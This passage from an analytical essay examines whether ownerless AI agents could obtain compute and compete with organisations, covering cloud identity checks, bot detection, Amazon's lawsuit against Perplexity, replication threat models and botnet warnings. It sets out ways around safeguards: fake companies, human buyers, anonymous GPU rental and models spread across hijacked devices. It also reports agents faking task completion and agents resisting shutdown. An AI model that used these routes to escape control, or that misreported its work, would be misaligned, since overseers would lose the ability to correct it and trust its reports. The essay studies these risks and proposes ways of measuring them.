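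### A planned or a spontaneous agent economy

Tomašev and colleagues consider what happens if such trade grows. They classify agent economies by whether somebody planned them and by how permeable they are to the human economy.

| | Mostly sealed off | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | A test market built for safe experiments | A market with designed rules and controlled links to ordinary money |
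| **Spontaneous** | A market that stays separate because agents and people find it hard to deal with each other | Agents simply take part in the existing economy |

*Virtual Agent Economies* expects that, unless somebody intervenes, an economy of AI agents will form without being planned and will be open to trade with the human economy. The trade seen so far is tiny, but it fits that description. Anybody with a wallet can buy or sell through x402, and USDC is easy to exchange for dollars.

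Such openness has risks. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading programs are thought to have caused. If agents traded heavily with companies, a similar failure among agents could quickly affect the companies' customers and staff.

No single company can prevent this by refusing to deal with agents, because permeability depends on what all companies do. Suppose each of 100 companies could make an extra $10,000 a year by selling to agents, but every company that did so added $500 a year to the expected losses of each of the 100. A company would be $9,500 better off by selling to agents, whatever the others did. If all 100 sold to them, each would have $50,000 in expected losses and end up $40,000 worse off. To avoid that, the companies would need a joint agreement or a rule imposed from outside.

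One proposed remedy is a separate currency that agents would use to trade with each other. Regulators could limit how quickly anybody exchanged it for ordinary money, so a crash among agents would spread more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, so some exchange would have to remain. An independent agent, for example, would still have to pay a cloud company that wants dollars.

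Another proposal adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin and would auction shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. Every user would receive the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for them. The result would be fair in Dworkin's sense if no user preferred somebody else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Equal budgets wouldn't make the agents equally good at bidding, and Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals. The scheme also gives the currency to people, possibly after they prove they are human, so an independent agent with no user would start with nothing. It would have to sell something to another agent before it could bid for its first GPU-hour.

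## What keeps the two apart?

Technical barriers, contract terms and their own lack of legal status make it hard for independent agents to deal with organisations' systems, but these obstacles do much less to stop the two from competing for the same chips. Companies built most of the barriers to prevent fraud or protect advertising, so the barriers also shut out some ordinary customers.

### Renting a machine

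An agent that wants its own server usually has to pass the cloud company's identity check first, which verifies that a real person or company is responsible for the account. Allen and colleagues found that AI models still struggle with this step. The cloud company pays for the check, honest customers lose some time, and people without the right documents can't rent a server.

In the United States, cloud companies largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to check customers' identities. The Department of Commerce proposed compulsory checks in January 2024. US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would need a formal programme for identifying customers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* says they would have to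 identify the "beneficial owner" of every account. That normally means the person who ultimately owns or controls the account. An independent agent may have no such person to name, unless someone agrees to be named as its owner. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* says that companies would have to record every customer's identity but verify it only for foreign customers.

The rule doesn't appear to have taken effect. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In May 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final rule as unpublished and said companies would have a year to comply. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has little reason to play down a rule that would bring it customers. On that schedule, a rule published in December 2026 wouldn't bind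 cloud companies until the end of 2027.

Smaller cloud companies would probably find compliance hardest. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* mentions audits and significant civil and criminal penalties. A programme that costs $100,000 a year would cost $1 per customer for a company with 100,000 customers and $100 per customer for one with 1,000. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), submitted to the department, states that most of the trade group's members are small or medium-sized. An unknown buyer can also rent a single GPU most easily from smaller companies, so the rule might raise the price of those GPUs even for agents that passed the check.

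China already has broader identity rules. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access and online publishing. Large Chinese cloud companies also ask for identity documents before renting out machines in mainland China.

Only the cloud company learns who a customer is from an identity check, so tracing the Amap agents to Tencent Cloud didn't reveal who was running them.

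Agents may also find sellers that ask fewer questions, including some that accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That seems right for an agent that needs one small server, but an agent that needs 16 H100s would have fewer sellers to choose from.

### Getting past a website's defences

Websites use bot detection to check whether a visitor is a person. A site may look at how fast the visitor clicks, which browser it claims to use and how many requests come from one address. It may also set a puzzle that is easier for people than for software. Because these tests measure behaviour, an agent that acts like a person can pass them, and a person who uses an AI assistant or unusual accessibility software may fail.

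Detection costs the site money, but the site may also lose advertising revenue without it. Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity* reports on a court brief from Digital Content Next, a trade body whose members include The New York Times and the Associated Press. The trade body argues that advertisers pay to reach humans, and that publishers who can't tell agents from subscribers will find advertising space harder to sell. One publisher, Salon, lost a mid-sized advertiser that was worried about the number of non-human visitors.

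There is little good evidence on how much web traffic is automated. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, put the automated share at 51% in 2024. That figure includes search-engine crawlers and simple scripts as well as AI agents, and Imperva benefits from a high number. The figure could also be too low, because such counts miss programs that pass for people.

A site's own records can't show what share of agents it stops, either. If it blocks 900 agents and fails to notice another 100, its records will show 900 agents, all blocked. Working out the true rate requires knowing how many agents tried. The Swarmchasers, who weren't selling protection, came fairly close to knowing this from their records of the agents' requests to Amap. About seven in ten attempts in their sample visibly failed, but the sample covered only one group of agents on one site, and some of the failures may have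 been technical faults.

Even an accurate rate can mislead, because agents can try again. If a defence has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, an agent has a 51% chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. A site can reduce this risk by blocking an address after a few failures, but the agent may look for another route. TechRadar reports that some agents at Amap even tried systems meant only for testing.

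A site could also admit agents on fixed terms. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that publishers choose between open content, which agents could read free up to a rate limit, and paid content. Payment would suit an independent agent with a wallet, since a site that sells each page separately has less need to know who is buying.

### Showing credentials

A site that wants to admit some agents and refuse others needs a way to recognise them. An agent can sign its requests with a cryptographic key, which shows that they come from whoever holds that key but not that the agent is honest. The agent's developer has to obtain and protect the credential, and the site has to check it. Hobbyists' assistants and small developers' products are the most likely to lack credentials.

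An independent agent could get a credential without a human name on it. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes EIP-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, among the protocols behind the new market. But if registering is cheap, an agent that has cheated its customers can abandon its old identity and register a new one. A sensible site would therefore give little weight to a new credential unless a known company vouched for it, which would make it hard for honest newcomers to get started.

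Shared records of an agent's past conduct might help, but *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) finds that systems which attach signed customer feedback to an agent's identity are not yet in use across the open web.

Arrangements between established companies are moving faster. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that it lets merchants sell through AI agents while remaining the official seller. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, has built a similar system. These systems make it easier for ChatGPT to buy a pair of shoes, but they probably help an agent with no company behind it much less.

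### Permissions and sandboxes inside a company

If a company admits a supplier's agent to read stock levels, permissions determine what the agent's account can see or change. The company's administrators have to set these permissions and update them as jobs change. If the permissions are too tight, an employee can't connect an assistant to a system they use every day, or the supplier has to email somebody for figures its agent could have fetched.

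Permission checks verify what an account is allowed to do, but not why somebody is using it. Wu describes *Van Buren v. United States*, in which a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate. His account allowed the search, although his department's policy forbade searching for that purpose. Permission checks also don't detect when the wrong person has the password, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

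The sandbox around a company's own agents typically allows connections only to approved addresses. The company pays to build and maintain the sandbox, which also makes the agents less useful. If a research agent can reach only ten approved data suppliers, it can't find an eleventh that sells the same data for half the price. The sandbox therefore prevents some honest trade, including trade with independent agents.

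### Why a platform might stay closed

Companies may also keep outside agents away because it is profitable. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical market in which consumers have assistant agents and businesses have service agents. Better language models allow "unscripted" dealings, in which the agents negotiate freely instead of filling in fixed forms. But they are "unrestricted" only if any agent may approach any other, and that depends largely on who controls the market.

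In "agentic walled gardens", a few large companies decide which agents can interact. The alternative is an open "web of agents", where assistants act like web browsers and service agents act like websites.

A platform's owner has fairly strong commercial reasons to keep it closed. The owner can remove fraudulent sellers, help customers find and compare the rest, and offer insurance against an agent's mistakes. Customers may want this protection, because cheating sellers easily fooled some of the models in Bansal and colleagues' simulated marketplace. The owner can also charge for a high place in the rankings. In March 2025, Meta gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its own platforms could reach.

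Staying closed also protects a platform's existing business. If a traveller's assistant could negotiate directly with every hotel, a booking site such as Expedia would find it harder to justify its fee. Rothschild and colleagues expect booking sites and similar businesses to survive if they offer something more, such as dispute resolution, but to make less profit because customers could easily switch.

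They also think closed platforms could disadvantage customers by giving a few companies a great deal of market power and leaving some people with separate assistants for work and home that couldn't coordinate. An open web of agents would avoid this, but companies and governments would first have to agree on standards and find ways to establish trust. All ten researchers work at Microsoft, and they name its Copilot among the assistants that could become closed platforms.

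An open system also needs someone to pay for its upkeep. The Semantic Web was an earlier project to label online information so that programs could interpret it. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* attributes its failure to a lack of revenue.

Advertising gives large stores another reason to exclude agents. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from it in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*. Suppose a store makes $2 in commission and $1 in advertising on each order, and 200 customers want to place their next order through an assistant that ignores advertisements. Admitting the assistant costs the store $200 in advertising income. Blocking it costs $3 for each customer who leaves, which is cheaper if fewer than 67 leave.

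A store that customers find hard to replace will therefore tend to block assistants, and a small shop will tend to let them in. That fits what Amazon and Shopify have done, though both have other reasons too. An independent agent is in a weak position because no human customer will leave if the store blocks it, so the store loses only what the agent itself would have spent.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

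The main US test case is still undecided. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. It says it had told Perplexity at least five times not to let agents use the store covertly, and that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. In March 2026 a district judge found "strong evidence" that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop.

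On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, lifted that order. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first decision by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is a tool, however advanced. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but the customer's own browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing the store.

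The ruling is narrow. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left other claims open. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacted Amazon from its developer's servers. Wu points out that AI companies are increasingly building agents that work this way.

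On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court rejected the request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Those claims could matter if the assistant contacts Amazon differently on Apple's devices.

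Without waiting for a final judgment, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store on 20 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon doesn't object to shopping agents in general, since its own "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

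Contract law may give websites more protection than hacking law. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, hadn't accessed LinkedIn "without authorization" by collecting public information. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, which LinkedIn could obtain because hiQ was a company it could sue.

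### Why an agent can't sign for itself

A contract gives each party rights and duties that a court can enforce. US law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, because a program cannot legally hold rights or duties. An agent can click "I agree", but the agreement can bind only a person or company behind it. If nobody is behind the agent, the other side may have no enforceable contract.

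For the same reason, nobody can sue the agent. If it runs up a $5,000 cloud bill it can't pay, the cloud company can delete the agent's machines, but it has to find a person or company to sue for the money. Courts generally look to the developer or operator. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge allowed a product liability claim against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. It would be harder to trace responsibility for an agent that had rewritten its own code and made several copies of itself.

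The Perplexity ruling doesn't help an independent agent much either. The court noted that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted by the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Wu would go further than the court and presume that any agent acting for a user shares that user's right of access, wherever the agent runs. An independent agent shopping for itself has no user whose rights it can share. Yet if only a person can break the hacking law, a website would still have to show that somebody, perhaps the developer who launched the agent, was responsible.

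A human or company can solve the contract problem by signing for the agent, but this makes the agent less independent. The signer is liable for the bill and can normally close the account. They may let the agent choose its own work for months, but they have a good reason to watch it and can stop it if the risk becomes too great. Setting up a company for the agent would limit the losses of the company's owner, though somebody would still control the company.

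Legislators could instead give agents a limited form of legal personality, similar to a company's. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent could then be sued or fined, and might have to buy insurance or put up a bond. The illustrative agent, with a surplus of $4.57 a day, would need three years to save for a $5,000 bond.

They mainly worry that developers would use this status to avoid blame. A developer could, for example, launch a harmful agent with $200 in its wallet and leave the victims only that money to claim. They therefore propose that the people who enable or profit from an agent remain partly liable.

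### No contact, but the same chips

These barriers mostly prevent contact. An agent that every company has blocked can still rent a GPU that one of those companies wanted.

| | Same limited supply of chips | Different chips |
|---|---|---|
| **They deal with each other** | A firm buys data from an agent, and both rent GPUs from one cloud company | A firm with its own data centre buys data from an agent on rented machines |
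| **They have no contact** | A firm blocks an agent, but both rent GPUs from one cloud company | A firm with its own data centre blocks an agent that runs on a home computer |

Identity checks at cloud companies are the exception, because they can keep an agent away from the chips themselves. But they may do little to protect other customers from higher prices. Suppose the spot market has 10,000 equally good GPUs, 8,000 at cloud companies that check identity and 2,000 at companies that don't. Independent agents want 500, so they rent from the companies that don't check, and the customers they displace move to the companies that do. If the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 1, as in the earlier example, the price rises by about 5% everywhere, just as it would have without any checks.

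The identity checks protect other customers only when agents want more than the 2,000 GPUs available without a check. If agents wanted 3,000, they would bid up the price of those 2,000, and the other 8,000 would remain available to customers who could prove their identity.

Blocking an agent can even increase its demand for chips. A model provider runs many customers' requests on the same GPUs, which keeps them busy. If the provider closes an agent's account, the agent may have to rent a whole GPU to run an open-weight model and leave that GPU idle for much of the day.

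## If they compete, which side has the advantage?

Organisations' systems would have the advantage in most ordinary business, because organisations get cheaper computing power and can borrow money, and because customers can sue them if something goes wrong. An independent agent can decide faster and ignore rules that bind a company, which helps most in crime and in work too small for a company to want. Independent agents could therefore be hard to remove completely while holding very little of the world's computing power.

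| Factor | Usual advantage | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compute | Organisations, through long contracts | Agents on hijacked machines, which pay nothing |
| Newest models | Organisations | Agents can buy the same public models while their accounts last |
| Data | Organisations, from their own customers and records | An agent with a source nobody else has |
| Credit | Organisations | A sponsor willing to lend to an agent |
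| Reputation | Organisations | Customers who care mainly about price |
| Speed of decision | Independent agents | Firms that let their systems act without approval |
| Freedom from rules | Independent agents | Human criminals, who ignore the same rules |

A low price per hour doesn't guarantee cheap work, because a buyer also pays for the hours it doesn't use:

**Cost per useful GPU-hour = price per hour ÷ share of hours used**

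A firm that pays $2.00 an hour under contract and keeps its GPUs busy half the time pays $4.00 for each useful hour. An independent agent that pays $2.74 an hour and works 90% of the time pays about $3.04. The agent's average cost is lower, but the firm can still undercut it whenever the firm looks for outside work, because the firm has already paid for its idle hours and an extra job in them costs almost nothing.

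Credit matters most when business is bad. The illustrative agent needed about $1,050 in reserve to have a good chance of never running out of money, whereas an established company could borrow to get through a few bad weeks. The company could also sell below cost for months to keep its customers.

Speed helps when an opportunity is brief. If a supplier lists an item at the wrong price for ten minutes, an agent with its own wallet can buy immediately, while a firm that needs an employee's approval will probably miss it. But a firm can approve purchases in advance up to a limit, as trading firms do with their automated systems. Fast decisions also require fast inference, which is harder to get on a small budget.

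Independent agents could gain far more from not having to follow rules than from speed. METR (2024) calculated that agents with 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud that tricks companies into paying criminals, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. $200 million would rent about 8,300 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each. That is a lot for agents with no owner, but only about 0.14% of what five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025. The agents would also have to compete with human criminals using the same models for the same fraud.

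### Why a lag of four months matters

An independent agent that avoids model providers has to use an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models lag the best closed ones by about four months. The lag is probably longer for most independent agents, because an agent with one older GPU can run only a small model.

Much of the profit from a new ability may come in the four months before open-weight models catch up. Suppose a new closed model can do a bookkeeping job with $1 of computing, when the old method cost $5. The first firms to offer the service can charge $4.50 and keep $3.50. Once an open-weight model can do the job too, anybody can enter the business, and the price falls towards the cheapest supplier's cost, say to $1.10. An independent agent that pays 37% more for its GPU time has costs of $1.37 and loses 27 cents on every job. It could have entered earlier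 by buying access to the closed model, but so could everybody else, and the price would then have fallen sooner.

A slightly less reliable model can also do much worse on long jobs, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. In a job with 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts. At 98%, it finishes 13%. If the client pays $10 for a finished job and each attempt costs $2, the better model makes an average profit of $1.66 per attempt and the worse one loses 67 cents. Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, which would narrow the gap.

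Companies could also copy any independent agent that did well. If a program can find customers, do the work and rent servers with nobody in charge, a company can run the same program, pay less for computing and keep the profit. It would have a reason to add copies until another one would barely cover its cost. The added competition would push prices down, and the original agent would have to survive at those prices while paying more for computing.

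Independent agents are most likely to last in work that companies don't want. If billing, support and legal checks cost a company $20 a month per customer, it won't serve somebody who pays $10. An agent that costs $42 a month to run could cover its costs with five such customers. If there were enough of these customers, a company might automate the checks and take over, so such a niche survives partly because it is small. Agents might also last in work with no deadline, which they could do on old chips that few others want to rent.

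Illegal work is a more worrying niche. Law-abiding companies stay out of it, and the risk of arrest keeps prices well above the cost of computing. An agent can't go to prison, although it can lose its wallet and servers.

### Does natural selection favour independent agents?

Independent agents might still gain ground if the successful ones spread and the rest disappeared. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a general version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on any population, living or not, if its members differ (variation), later members resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). The traits that help a variant spread then become more common, whether or not anybody wants them. Hendrycks expects those traits to include gaining power and deceiving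 people.

Independent agents would easily meet the retention condition, because a computer can copy a model and its instructions exactly. Exact copying also makes variation less certain. Variation could come from developers who launch agents with different instructions, or from agents that edit their own, though most of those edits would probably be useless or harmful.

Unequal reproduction is the condition with the least evidence. Nobody has documented a line of independent agents that kept copying itself outside an experiment, so there are no growth rates to compare.

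Selection can also be slow. If 1% of agents have a trait that gives them 10% more surviving copies per generation, then:

**Odds of having the trait after n generations = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ**

The trait takes about 48 generations to spread to half the population. That is eight months if a generation lasts five days and almost two years if it lasts two weeks, by which time the agents' original model would be badly out of date. A trait that doubles the number of surviving copies would spread that far in only about seven generations. Defenders could create selection that strong, because if a removal campaign misses one type of agent, that type is left to repopulate.

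Selection already acts more strongly on organisations' systems than on independent agents, which have to earn the money for a second server before they can run another copy. Developers build many versions, keep the training methods that worked and drop the rest. A large customer can move millions of tasks to a better model within days, and an owner can delete a system that causes trouble.

Customers and owners won't necessarily select for good behaviour, though. A customer who can't check the work may reward a system that only appears to have finished it, and METR found agents at leading companies making hard tasks look finished when they weren't. Hendrycks worried mainly that competition between companies and between armies could push each to give AI systems more power because its rivals had. His argument therefore applies at least as much to organisations' own systems as to agents without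 owners.

### The dispute over rogue agents' share of chips

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether independent agents could get enough chips for this competition to matter. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that agents able to obtain resources, copy themselves and adapt were an underrated danger, and called for an international treaty to stop them from spreading. The post gave a 60% probability that such agents, if they could also hide and resist shutdown, would start a gradual, irreversible loss of human control.

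Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented on the post that this wasn't a very compelling threat from models of roughly human ability. The agents would have to keep evading people trying to shut them down while improving as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power. He thought it would be hard to stop them from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. More agents could do more work, but they would also be easier to detect. Ngo also considered the argument from natural selection fairly weak.

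Other commenters doubted that anyone could block lawful rental. One listed ways around a block, such as recruiting people to buy graphics cards in shops or setting up fake AI companies to order chips. Dozens or hundreds of separate groups of agents, each with its own security, might survive even a determined campaign against them, as some insurgencies and hacker networks have. Another commenter had just rented three machines, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the three machines would cost about $1,600 a day.

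The commenters also worked out whether agents could run a very large model on ordinary rented machines. A model with 10 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 10 terabytes. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so 20 machines would hold the model with some room to spare. Each machine would run part of the model and pass about 32 kilobytes per token to the next. A one-gigabyte-per-second connection could therefore handle around 30,000 tokens a second, which is borderline but probably workable. Blocking access to specialised clusters alone wouldn't stop a group that could afford about $10,500 a day.

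The two sides disagreed less about the agents' share of chips than about whether anyone could remove the agents completely. The commenter who listed the ways around a block also thought the world could keep rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply. That commenter didn't claim the agents would reach 5% of all GPUs, and expected their position to worsen as manufacturers and governments handled new chips more carefully.

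The agents' share of all GPUs can shrink even while they acquire more. Say they start with 6,100 out of 6.1 million GPUs, or 0.1%, and double their holdings in a year. If the total triples in that time, their share falls to about 0.07%.

Events since 2024 give each side some support. The US government still hasn't published its final rule on identity checks, and small cloud companies still rent out single GPUs, so it remains fairly easy for independent agents to rent computing power legally. But AI laboratories have bought so much capacity in advance that unknown buyers are competing for what is left.

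If a slowdown in AI development stopped the laboratories from improving their models, rogue agents would have more time to catch up. Ngo thought that a world able to agree on a slowdown that large could probably also agree to restrict rogue agents. Another commenter accepted that this would reduce the risk, but guessed that powerful agents at large might still make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Defenders would keep their current models under a pause in training, but would lose one of their main advantages under a ban on using the strongest models.

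### Amodei's warning about a botnet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the most prominent warning of a sudden gain by AI agents. In a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, he worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*. He worried that it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was describing what a swarm might be able to do, not predicting that one would do it.

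A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that follow remote commands, and criminals have built very large ones without AI. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, reports that in 2016 a program called Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. It also reports that in March 2026 US, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices in total, mostly cameras, video recorders and wifi routers. Those devices can flood a website with traffic, but most are far too weak to run a useful language model.

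Within days of Amodei's forecast, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that many security experts doubted it. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun argues that agents would need huge amounts of computing power and that the necessary chips are scarce. He thinks agents would need human help to get many more chips. Vishal Misra says the internet's variety protects it, because its millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems.

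Misra's point is a good reason to doubt a takeover of the whole internet, but many businesses depend on the same few companies. In 2024, one security firm's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals around the world, according to Boston 25 News. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack could be a disaster without affecting the whole internet.

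Anthropic tried to answer the objection about computing power in October. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that Anthropic found models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks needed for self-replication, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. They did replicate across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such models could combine the computing power of many cheap hijacked devices, and might eventually break into data centres.

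A rough calculation suggests that a model spread across cheap devices could be very slow. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes. If each hijacked television can spare 500 megabytes, the model needs 30 of them, and the computation for each token has to pass through all 30 in turn. With a delay of 50 milliseconds at each connection, the model would take 1.5 seconds per token and 50 minutes to write 2,000 tokens. It would also stop whenever an owner unplugged a television, unless the agent kept spares. A single hijacked gaming computer with a good graphics card would be far more useful.

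Outside experts disagreed about the results. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that Anthropic's post was an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more concerned. He worried about a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, that could improvise new ways into devices. Mirai could use only the methods its authors had given it.

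Defenders have AI too, and usually better models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, uses the company's most capable models to look for flaws in software. One repair can protect every device that installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each device separately. But finding a flaw doesn't repair the old cameras and routers that have it. If 10 million devices share a flaw and defenders fix 95% of them, 500,000 are still vulnerable, not far below the number Mirai infected at its peak. Defenders also have to pay for their computing, while an agent on hijacked machines does not.

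The July swarm lost its models when OpenAI's test runs ended, so it was not persistent in the sense that Amodei fears. A lasting swarm would need models running somewhere their developer couldn't reach. The evidence so far makes it plausible that AI agents could form a botnet that spreads through neglected devices and is difficult to remove, but it doesn't show that they could control the entire internet by September 2027. Even a large botnet of cameras and televisions would give them little of the computing power that organisations use.

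### How to tell who is gaining ground

Several measurements would be more informative than the number of reported incidents.

| Measurement | Sign that independent agents are gaining ground | How researchers could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI chips | Their share rises, and not just their number of chips | Confidential reports from cloud companies on accounts with no verified owner |
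| Copying rate and takedown rate | Copies start faster than defenders remove them | Tracking known groups of copies over several weeks |
| Income after all costs | Agents stay in profit for six months without top-ups or repairs | Audits of wallets, bills and server logs |
| Lag of models that fit on one GPU | The lag shrinks | Testing small open-weight and leading closed models on the same long tasks |
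| Access to anonymous rental | More sellers rent GPUs without an identity check | Test purchases |

The share of chips is the most direct measure and the hardest to get, because an agent that rents through a fake company looks like any other customer. Auditing an agent's income would be easier if its developer volunteered it. The auditors would have to trace payments to real customers, since a developer could otherwise make an agent look profitable by using another wallet to buy its services.

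The cheapest first step would be for researchers to make test purchases. Every three months, they could try to rent one GPU and then a machine with eight from the same 100 cloud companies, without giving a verified identity, and publish how many agreed and what they charged. If 40 agreed at first and only 15 did two years later, that would support Ngo's view that it is fairly easy to stop independent agents from paying for computing power. If the number stayed at 40, the commenters who doubted him would have the better case.
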